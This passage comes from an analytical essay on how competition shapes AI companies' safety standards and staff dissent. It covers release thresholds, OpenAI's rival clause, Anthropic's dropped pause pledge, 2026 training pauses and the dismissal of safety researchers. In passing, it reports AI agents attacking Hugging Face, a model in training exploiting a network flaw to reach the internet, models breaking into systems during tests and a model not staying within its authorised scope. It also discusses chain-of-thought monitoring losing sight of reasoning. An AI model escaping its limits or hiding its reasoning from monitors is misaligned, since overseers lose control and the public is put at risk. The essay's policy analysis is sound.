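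The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated tests and user trials overrule the people who sensed a problem. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, arguing that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the release, that odd models are common, and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad.

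Both could be right. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 25, only seven of them faulty. Abandoning all 25 would waste 18 sound updates. But the company could spend another week investigating the testers' concerns about each one, and the delay might be worthwhile to catch seven bad releases. OpenAI wrote as if its only choices had been to launch the update or withhold it.

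OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and user trials look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

A company rarely gains by admitting such a mistake, which makes OpenAI's account more believable. But OpenAI chose what to include, and it didn't say who made the decision, how strongly the testers expressed their doubts, or whether anyone was working to a deadline. A mistake about measurement may also be easier to admit than a rushed launch. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* concludes that the company released the update prematurely. That is fair if "prematurely" means before adequate testing, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that anyone was in a hurry.

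| Factor | Launch of May 2024 | Update of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders fix the date before results exist | Good evidence | No evidence |
| A threshold hides how much risk remains | Some: a medium rating was enough for release | Some: tests for problems such as deception mostly didn't block launches |
| Clear commercial measures outweigh vague unease | No evidence | Good evidence, from OpenAI itself |
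| Nobody owns the whole risk | No evidence | Some: research on emotional reliance hadn't become part of the release process |
| Safety staff or testers can't block a release | Some: staff worked to a date that leaders had set | Some: OpenAI launched despite the testers' doubts |

The three testers wrote the same sentence for different reasons, and the people who approved the April update most resemble the one who noticed a problem, weighed it and went ahead. They heard the warning and misjudged it. The account gives no sign that their shares influenced them, but it can't rule that out. Both cases are public because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often releases go this way.

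### "Ethics suppression" at four companies

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and offers a general explanation for why safety concerns lose out. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has ethical oversight on paper but the oversight has little effect on its decisions. He distinguishes this, which can happen even if everyone is sincere, from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show.

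Frimpong proposes five mechanisms. Reviewers lack the power to challenge or change a decision. Faster development leaves them less time. Managers put speed and market position first. So many departments share responsibility that nobody clearly holds it. Companies publicize their ethics work but give it little authority. The list is useful for examining a release because these mechanisms overlap heavily with its steps. Frimpong's best advice is to ask whether reviewers can change a decision when a delay would be expensive, rather than count principles and committees.

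His study is much weaker as evidence that competition is the cause. He chose companies partly because they had documented controversies, so he was bound to find some. He didn't compare them with a company under little pressure. He worked alone, using public documents and press reports but no interviews, and acknowledges that he can't tell from such sources how companies make decisions internally.

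The cases also fit his theory unevenly. For Google, he relies on the dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and on reports of cuts to ethics teams. The articles he cites on these events date from 2019 to 2021. Google had competitors then, but the race to release chatbots can't explain the events because ChatGPT only set it off in late 2022. At Microsoft he found less visible conflict, yet he still treats the company as an example of oversight under strain. The theory is hard to test if both open conflict and its absence count as support for it.

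In August 2026, a few weeks after the journal accepted Frimpong's paper, OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra, for safety reasons. So oversight can affect expensive decisions at one of the four companies in his paper. This is consistent with his theory, because he expects the influence of ethics to rise and fall with public scrutiny, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

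Internal records would provide a better test. Researchers could check how often safety staff got a delay when they asked for one, and whether they succeeded less often when a rival was about to launch. Some of these records may come out in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged, in a claim still unproven, that the company had a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

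### When thresholds and deadlines help

Without thresholds, a release would depend on who was in the room, how well they argued and how much they wanted the launch. A company that chooses a threshold before it sees the results gets some of the same protection against bias that people in the lawsuit experiments got from guessing the award before they learned their side. A written limit also helps a junior tester object, because it is easier to tell a senior colleague that a score is above the company's limit than that you have a bad feeling about the product he has spent a year on.

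Astra shows that a threshold can burden the company that wrote it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research and says that monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use.

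The threshold wasn't the only reason for these measures, because OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face attack. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards to match, but in 2025 it hadn't yet specified any. Staff therefore had to decide what would be safe enough while a major launch was waiting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning. The safeguards may have been good enough, but a standard written before the model existed would have been easier to trust.

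OpenAI handled its uncertainty about Astra better than the tester handled hers. It took precautions as if the model had crossed the threshold, while she wrote "below the threshold" despite her doubts. Thresholds protect the public best when companies treat a model that might have crossed one as if it had, and decide in advance how to handle problems such as crashed runs. Thresholds also need to measure the right thing, since even the strictest cyber threshold would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o.

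A written argument may work better for dangers that nobody can yet score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers document their argument that a model is safe before they continue training it. The company admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, it was describing separate protections for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Checks at the earlier stages could also help with deadlines, since a problem found during research is easier to fix than one found nine days before a launch.

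Deadlines have a similar defence. There is always another test to run, so a reviewer who dislikes a product could delay it forever. A fixed date forces someone to decide, but it can be a date for the decision rather than for the launch. If the tester's company had promised only to decide by the end of the month, she could have reported that the test was inconclusive, and the executives could have met their deadline by choosing to wait.

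## How do a company's safety standards change under competition?

The tester's company allows two weeks for safety tests. Suppose it allowed ten weeks for its first model and has cut the time by a fifth before each release since then. Seven cuts bring ten weeks down to about two. The last cut saved only about four days, and nobody ever proposed cutting the tests from ten weeks to two.

Each cut may have had a good reason. Staff automated some tests and dropped others that never found anything. But a reason for saving four days doesn't justify saving eight weeks in total, and nobody has to justify the total if people compare each schedule only with the last one. Fast hiring makes this more likely, because few staff then know from experience how the company tested its early models.

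When no visible harm follows from shortening safety tests, people start to believe that the tests were long enough, as in other cases of normalisation of deviance. But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every release had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a company would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without one. Early models may also have been harmless because they couldn't do much. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that until then "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy. If so, its good record is little evidence of how well its safeguards would work on a stronger model.

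A manager can defend spending two weeks on tests by pointing out that a competitor spends only one. But the competitor may be careless, or may have a weaker model that needs less testing.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 (March 2023). Shortly after those reports, OpenAI published the second version of its framework and made its case for faster testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that "can keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would still carry out slower studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

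This is a reasonable defence for small updates, and a short automated review may be more thorough than a long manual one. But OpenAI was fitting its tests to its release schedule, when it could have set release dates by how long the tests needed. The number of weeks spent testing doesn't show whether standards fell. OpenAI could find out by hiding known faults in a model and comparing how many its testers catch in a week with how many they catch in a month.

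Small gains in capability can also add up. Under the framework, if OpenAI fine-tunes (trains a little further) a model it has already judged to be below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless staff have reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. If they compare each version only with the one before, several modest gains could together take a model over the threshold without any of them seeming significant.

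### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI change its safety requirements in response to rivals' conduct. OpenAI writes that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached three conditions. It must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back this up. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

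OpenAI's reason is that a reckless release by another developer could raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This argument has some merit. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI stops few attackers by refusing the same help, and the refusals annoy many honest users.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, and its conditions do allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, although eight times as many attempts on its model would then succeed. Whether that raises the overall risk depends on how many of those attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model, which is hard to know. The people making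 the estimate would probably hold shares in OpenAI, which would be losing customers to the rival.

Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to that judgment. But it measures some dangers against a fixed point, which doesn't change when rivals release dangerous models. For example, a model reaches the High level for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.

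The clause was probably still in force in late 2026. OpenAI's Astra announcement of 1 September linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. On 5 November the company again used the framework's levels, rating a new model for security researchers as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August but doesn't seem to have said whether the clause will stay. There is also no sign that it has used the clause, and doing so would require a public announcement.

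The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion, the category in which OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. But it also made AI self-improvement a separate category and set out how staff must show that safeguards work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned that the company's list of changes is incomplete, so readers can't easily tell from it whether the standards became stricter or looser overall.

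### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In an explanation quoted in part by Axios, Anthropic argued that if one AI developer paused to implement safety measures while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

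The exception grew in stages. The first version of the policy, from 2023, raised the possibility of loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk. By 2026, a rival close behind could be enough to trigger the exception. Neither change looks enormous on its own, but going from a rogue state to an ordinary competitor is a very large change overall.

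Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise it wouldn't keep is worse than none, because governments and other companies might rely on it. It may also be right that pausing alone would do little good. But a company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing, so a promise to pause only when it has such a lead applies when it is least needed.

### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

Six months later, OpenAI did pause some of its work. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

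These measures followed a public incident, but OpenAI also cited early test results for Astra, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company denied acting solely because of the breach. Some of the changes addressed a gap in monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some training and test runs in which models used tools went unmonitored. It then extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

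The next pause followed another incident, on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report. This incident happened inside OpenAI's own systems, and the public learned of it from the company.

OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. OpenAI says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October. If the report is right, OpenAI shelved the launch because of a test result, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company.

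OpenAI hasn't quantified its losses from the pauses, but they clearly disrupted its research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* cites Amelia Glaese, a vice president, who said that staff couldn't continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. Losing time may hurt a company in a race more than losing computing power, because OpenAI can buy more chips to make up for the fifth that monitoring uses but can't recover two weeks. OpenAI also slowed down while Meta was hurrying, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests, so competition doesn't always set its standards.

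### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first delay of 2026 came before the July attack, with the company holding back Mythos, a powerful model, from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause in the month the delay began, so its written rules became weaker while its conduct, at least in this case, became more careful.

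Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. Yet Anthropic had already found that its models had broken into real systems during tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments (settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It took both steps after disclosing the break-ins.

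On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay. Anthropic would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted this and the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

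Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay would use up about a ninth to a quarter of the lead over China. The same story reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then, and safety work has to move twice as fast to keep up.

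Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing the products that earn money now, including two new models on 9 November. Its prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The blogger concedes that something probably was delayed, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. I think this concession is important because the prospectus makes the delay more credible, even if it also makes the November announcement less of a new sacrifice.

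Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the safety delay was announced. An employee with the average holding, worth $44 million at the listing price, would have gained about $7.7 million on paper. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, and investors could have read about a delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier. One day's trading can't show that investors reward caution, but it does suggest that staff shouldn't assume every safety delay will make them poorer.

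### Erosion or revision?

People who think competition weakens safety commitments can point to the rival clause and the lost pledge, both of which let a company do less if others do less. No outsider can hold a company to a policy it is free to rewrite. People who think companies revise their rules as they learn can point to the pauses, and to the fact that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write rules for the models of 2026.

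Altman takes the second view. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that the older frameworks had served their purpose but dealt mainly with releasing finished models, and that companies now needed tools for developing models safely. The Hugging Face attack supports his point, since unreleased models carried it out. OpenAI has begun to document its safety argument before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

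The reasons that the companies gave for each change are a useful guide, though they may not be the whole explanation.

| Change | Direction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rival clause, April 2025 | Looser | A rival's release could limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | Looser | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Looser | Others might carry on without safeguards |
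| OpenAI pauses training and extends monitoring, August 2026 | Stricter | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results |
| OpenAI stops its most capable models for 11 days, September 2026 | Stricter | A model got round network limits |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Stricter | A higher standard, with no particular incident |

Companies have both loosened and tightened their safety standards under competition, so standards do not only fall. But competition could still erode them between accidents, if a company let its standards slip for two years, tightened them after an accident and then let them slip again. Better evidence will come from what companies do when a rival is about to launch and no journalist is asking about safety.

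The companies also gave different reasons for tightening and loosening their rules. They mostly tightened them because of incidents or test results, while in two of the three looser changes they cited what rivals might do. If they were simply learning about the risks, they should sometimes find that a danger is smaller than they feared and relax a rule for that reason. OpenAI's change on persuasion comes closest, but the company relied on its definition of severe harm and didn't claim new evidence that persuasive models are safe. Six changes are too few to prove anything, and somebody else might choose a different six, but these fit an explanation in which companies raise their standards in response to evidence and lower them under competition.

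It also matters whether a company anticipated the change when it wrote its earlier rules. OpenAI's caution over Astra followed the framework's rule on Critical models, which the company had written 16 months earlier, when nobody knew how much it would have to give up to comply. That is good evidence that the framework had some influence on the company's decisions. But OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still linking to the old version when it gave Astra that rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, had already noted that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, so the company can hardly claim to have learned of this gap in 2026.

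Anthropic's policy also provided for exceptions, but an exception can weaken a rule even when it is written in advance. An exception that lets a company relax its standards when rivals are reckless is most convincing if the company says beforehand what counts as reckless, who decides, and when the old standard returns. If the company doesn't say when the old standard returns, a temporary exception can easily become the baseline for the next change.

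Both companies now say that caution makes them lose ground to competitors. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards on 30 November. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The proposal isn't purely selfless, since common rules would also suit companies that are already ahead, but it is an admission by one of the leading developers that competition penalizes careful companies.

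Anthropic's next decision is due in January 2027. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders won't know whether the company finished the safety work or went ahead without finishing it. OpenAI's rewritten framework will be easier to judge, because anyone can check whether it still contains the clause about rivals.

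## What do staff do once they notice a conflict?

The tester who thought the launch should wait, but wrote "below the threshold", kept silent. She could have resigned, argued with her manager, or asked her colleagues to join her in refusing to sign. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". By "loyalty" he meant an attachment that holds people back from leaving and so makes them more likely to complain. Silence doesn't imply loyalty, since an employee who keeps quiet may care nothing for the company and just be waiting for her shares to vest.

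Silence also leaves no trace, so staff probably look bolder from outside than they are.

### Four resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for keeping smarter-than-human AI under control, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike may have given up unvested shares by leaving, but he was able to continue similar research at Anthropic, which he joined later that month.

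Scripps News reported that two more researchers resigned within a week of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that an advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and to make them more dependent on it. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure the company acted on its principles. Hitzig's objection is easier to assess because she named a product and explained how it could change the company's incentives. Neither resignation seems to have changed a decision, and it isn't clear what either researcher gave up.

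Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 had a much larger effect. He objected that AI models were developing faster than companies could control them. He told an interviewer that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing", and that eventually something snapped. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks later, so he may have given up a great deal of money, though the amount is unclear.

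Within days, staff who kept their jobs began to repeat his warning under their own names. According to The Irish Times, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted similar fears, and members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. That Saturday, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

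Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many of these people. But colleagues who had shared their worries only in private chats could now agree with a public statement, which is easier than being the first to make one.

Giving up unvested shares is good evidence that a person is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right about the danger, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

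### Warnings and open letters

Some staff warn their managers and stay. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats discuss one such warning. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from the New York Times, so it reached Constantin third-hand. If the account is accurate, the employees' warning reached the right people but made no difference.

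An open letter is harder for executives to ignore. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes and other violations, so they didn't help the signatories, who feared risks that weren't yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators.

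The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which staff across the industry signed after the Hugging Face attack, called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch. Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing" while she was a researcher at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading developers (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Her guess implies a combined workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

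Signing the 2026 letter was probably less risky than signing the earlier one. The 13 signatories of the earlier letter had criticized their own employers' contracts. The 2026 letter asked for limits that would apply to every company, so an employee could sign it and still believe her own employer was the most careful. Amodei and Altman could endorse pacing in September for the same reason.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project, aims to go beyond collecting signatures and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. She advised people who were thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying. The coalition is too new for anyone to know whether a company would change a release date because of it.

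### The price of criticizing OpenAI

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had nearly $2 million at stake when he refused to sign. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it wouldn't cancel former employees' vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

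Equity usually discourages people from leaving, because they lose whatever hasn't vested. These agreements also discouraged them from speaking after they left, perhaps for life. So if someone left OpenAI before mid-2024 without criticizing it at the time, that doesn't mean they had no criticisms.

Staff who stay and speak up can still lose their jobs, and outsiders find it hard to tell why. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the discrimination. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Coworkers who don't know which account is true may decide not to risk speaking up.

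### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Balesni and Korbak had jointly led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the working notes that many AI models write before they answer. Researchers can read these notes to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. By the summer of 2026, some staff worried that new designs would let models reason at length without writing much down. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, had written a similar one. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated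 the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the logs.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff suspected that Greenblatt had passed on the secret. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

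OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

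The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. In a joint letter, the three said they talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

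Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had needed access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its reason for dismissing her unclear.

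OpenAI could have had good reasons. The design of a leading model is very valuable to rivals. Anthropic also tells its staff not to discuss model designs with METR, even though it gives METR's people access similar to an employee's. People who campaign for safety can break confidentiality rules like anyone else, and employers often have legal reasons not to publish details of a dismissal.

But OpenAI's public explanation is too vague for anyone to check. The company had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

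The two accounts are partly compatible, because the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in people who had caused it less trouble. OpenAI could test this by checking what happened to other employees who used Signal to talk to outsiders about work. If disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, as Korbak says, there should be plenty of such employees. The messages that could have settled the matter may no longer exist.

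Balesni seems unsure what happened. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he says part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer.

The House Democrats who described the earlier warning also asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals since.

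Other staff had to decide how to behave without knowing OpenAI's reasons. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral source, but the fear would be reasonable. Before his dismissal, he had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Colleagues who had found that post reassuring would presumably have felt less safe speaking up after he was dismissed.

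The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organizations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would help even if the dismissals were justified, because staff who don't know what is allowed will avoid even some things that are. If the tester has to guess whether she may tell an auditor about five crashed runs, she probably won't mention them.

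### One refusal or six

Suppose a company has ten testers qualified to sign off on a dangerous model. If one refuses, the other nine cover her work, the company replaces her within a month, and the launch goes ahead. If six refuse together, the other four can't finish the tests, and the launch has to wait. All ten might want a delay, yet each could sign off because she expects the others to.

Suppose an employee is deciding whether to refuse, and she needs at least five of her nine colleagues to join her. If she thinks they decide independently and each has a 30% chance of refusing, her chance of getting at least five is about 10%. If she thinks each has a 70% chance, it is about 90%.

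Now suppose she keeps her job if at least six refuse, but loses both the job and her unvested shares if fewer do. If she sees a 10% chance that enough will refuse, she should join them only if the delay matters to her more than nine times as much as what she would lose, whereas at 90% it need only matter more than a ninth as much. She thinks the model is equally dangerous in both cases and has changed only her estimate of whether enough colleagues will refuse. If staff underestimate how worried their colleagues are, as the computer science students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey seemed to, a team could fail to act even though most of its members would have joined in.

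A conditional promise would reduce the risk. Each tester could tell someone they all trust, "I will refuse if at least five others do." That person would reveal the names only after six testers had made the promise. If only four came forward, their manager would never know. Finding someone all ten trust would be hard, especially at a company that checks personal phones when it suspects a leak.

OpenAI's staff have shown how much power they have when they act together. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, which he did within days. But the threat served their financial interests, because the crisis had put a planned sale of staff shares at risk. Refusing to release a model could cost staff money, so it would be harder to organize. It would also probably involve far fewer people, and executives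 could more easily wait them out.

Six testers can make the same mistake as one, and a joint refusal gives them power over a decision that isn't theirs alone. Asking for three weeks to repeat the tests would be easier to justify than demanding the right to stop the launch.

### Who stays behind?

Hirschman started by asking why Nigeria's railways remained bad even though customers could easily switch to trucks. He concluded that the trucks were part of the problem, because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to them and no longer complained about the trains. The railway's managers weren't under enough financial pressure to care about losing their business.

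An AI developer can lose its most demanding employees in the same way. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 safety staff would object to a rushed launch. Each year a third of the people who would object leave, compared with a tenth of the others, and the company replaces everyone who leaves. Even if 30% of the new hires would also object, the number of objectors falls to about 19 after three years and eventually settles at around 11. The company hasn't lowered its hiring standards or dismissed anyone for speaking up. A typical team of ten would start with three people willing to object and end up with one, who would have little hope of finding five others. (Selective hiring would reduce the number further.)

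These rates are invented, and the effect would disappear if objectors left no faster than their colleagues. What Hirschman calls loyalty can keep objectors from leaving faster. People who believe in a company's mission may put up with more before they leave, and argue harder in the meantime.

This is a good argument for staying. Someone who stays also knows what the company is doing now, while a former employee's knowledge quickly goes out of date. Through his work with METR, Korbak helped outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack while he was still an insider, and their report revealed how serious it was. The report also contributed to a resignation at a rival company. Coxon told the Journal that it had shocked him, and he resigned within two weeks of its publication. His warning then prompted staff at several companies to speak publicly.

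An employee who expects to lose her influence the first time she objects publicly will be tempted to save her objection for something worse. But if each launch is only slightly riskier than the last, she may never object. Her managers also know what she would lose by leaving, so a threat to resign is less credible from someone with $5 million in unvested shares than from someone whose shares have all vested.

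Leaving is probably better for someone whose managers ignore them, or whose work mainly reassures outsiders that the company is careful. The choice is harder for the tester. Her replacement might sign without hesitation, but her doubts don't help the company if she signs every report too.

### What does the law protect?

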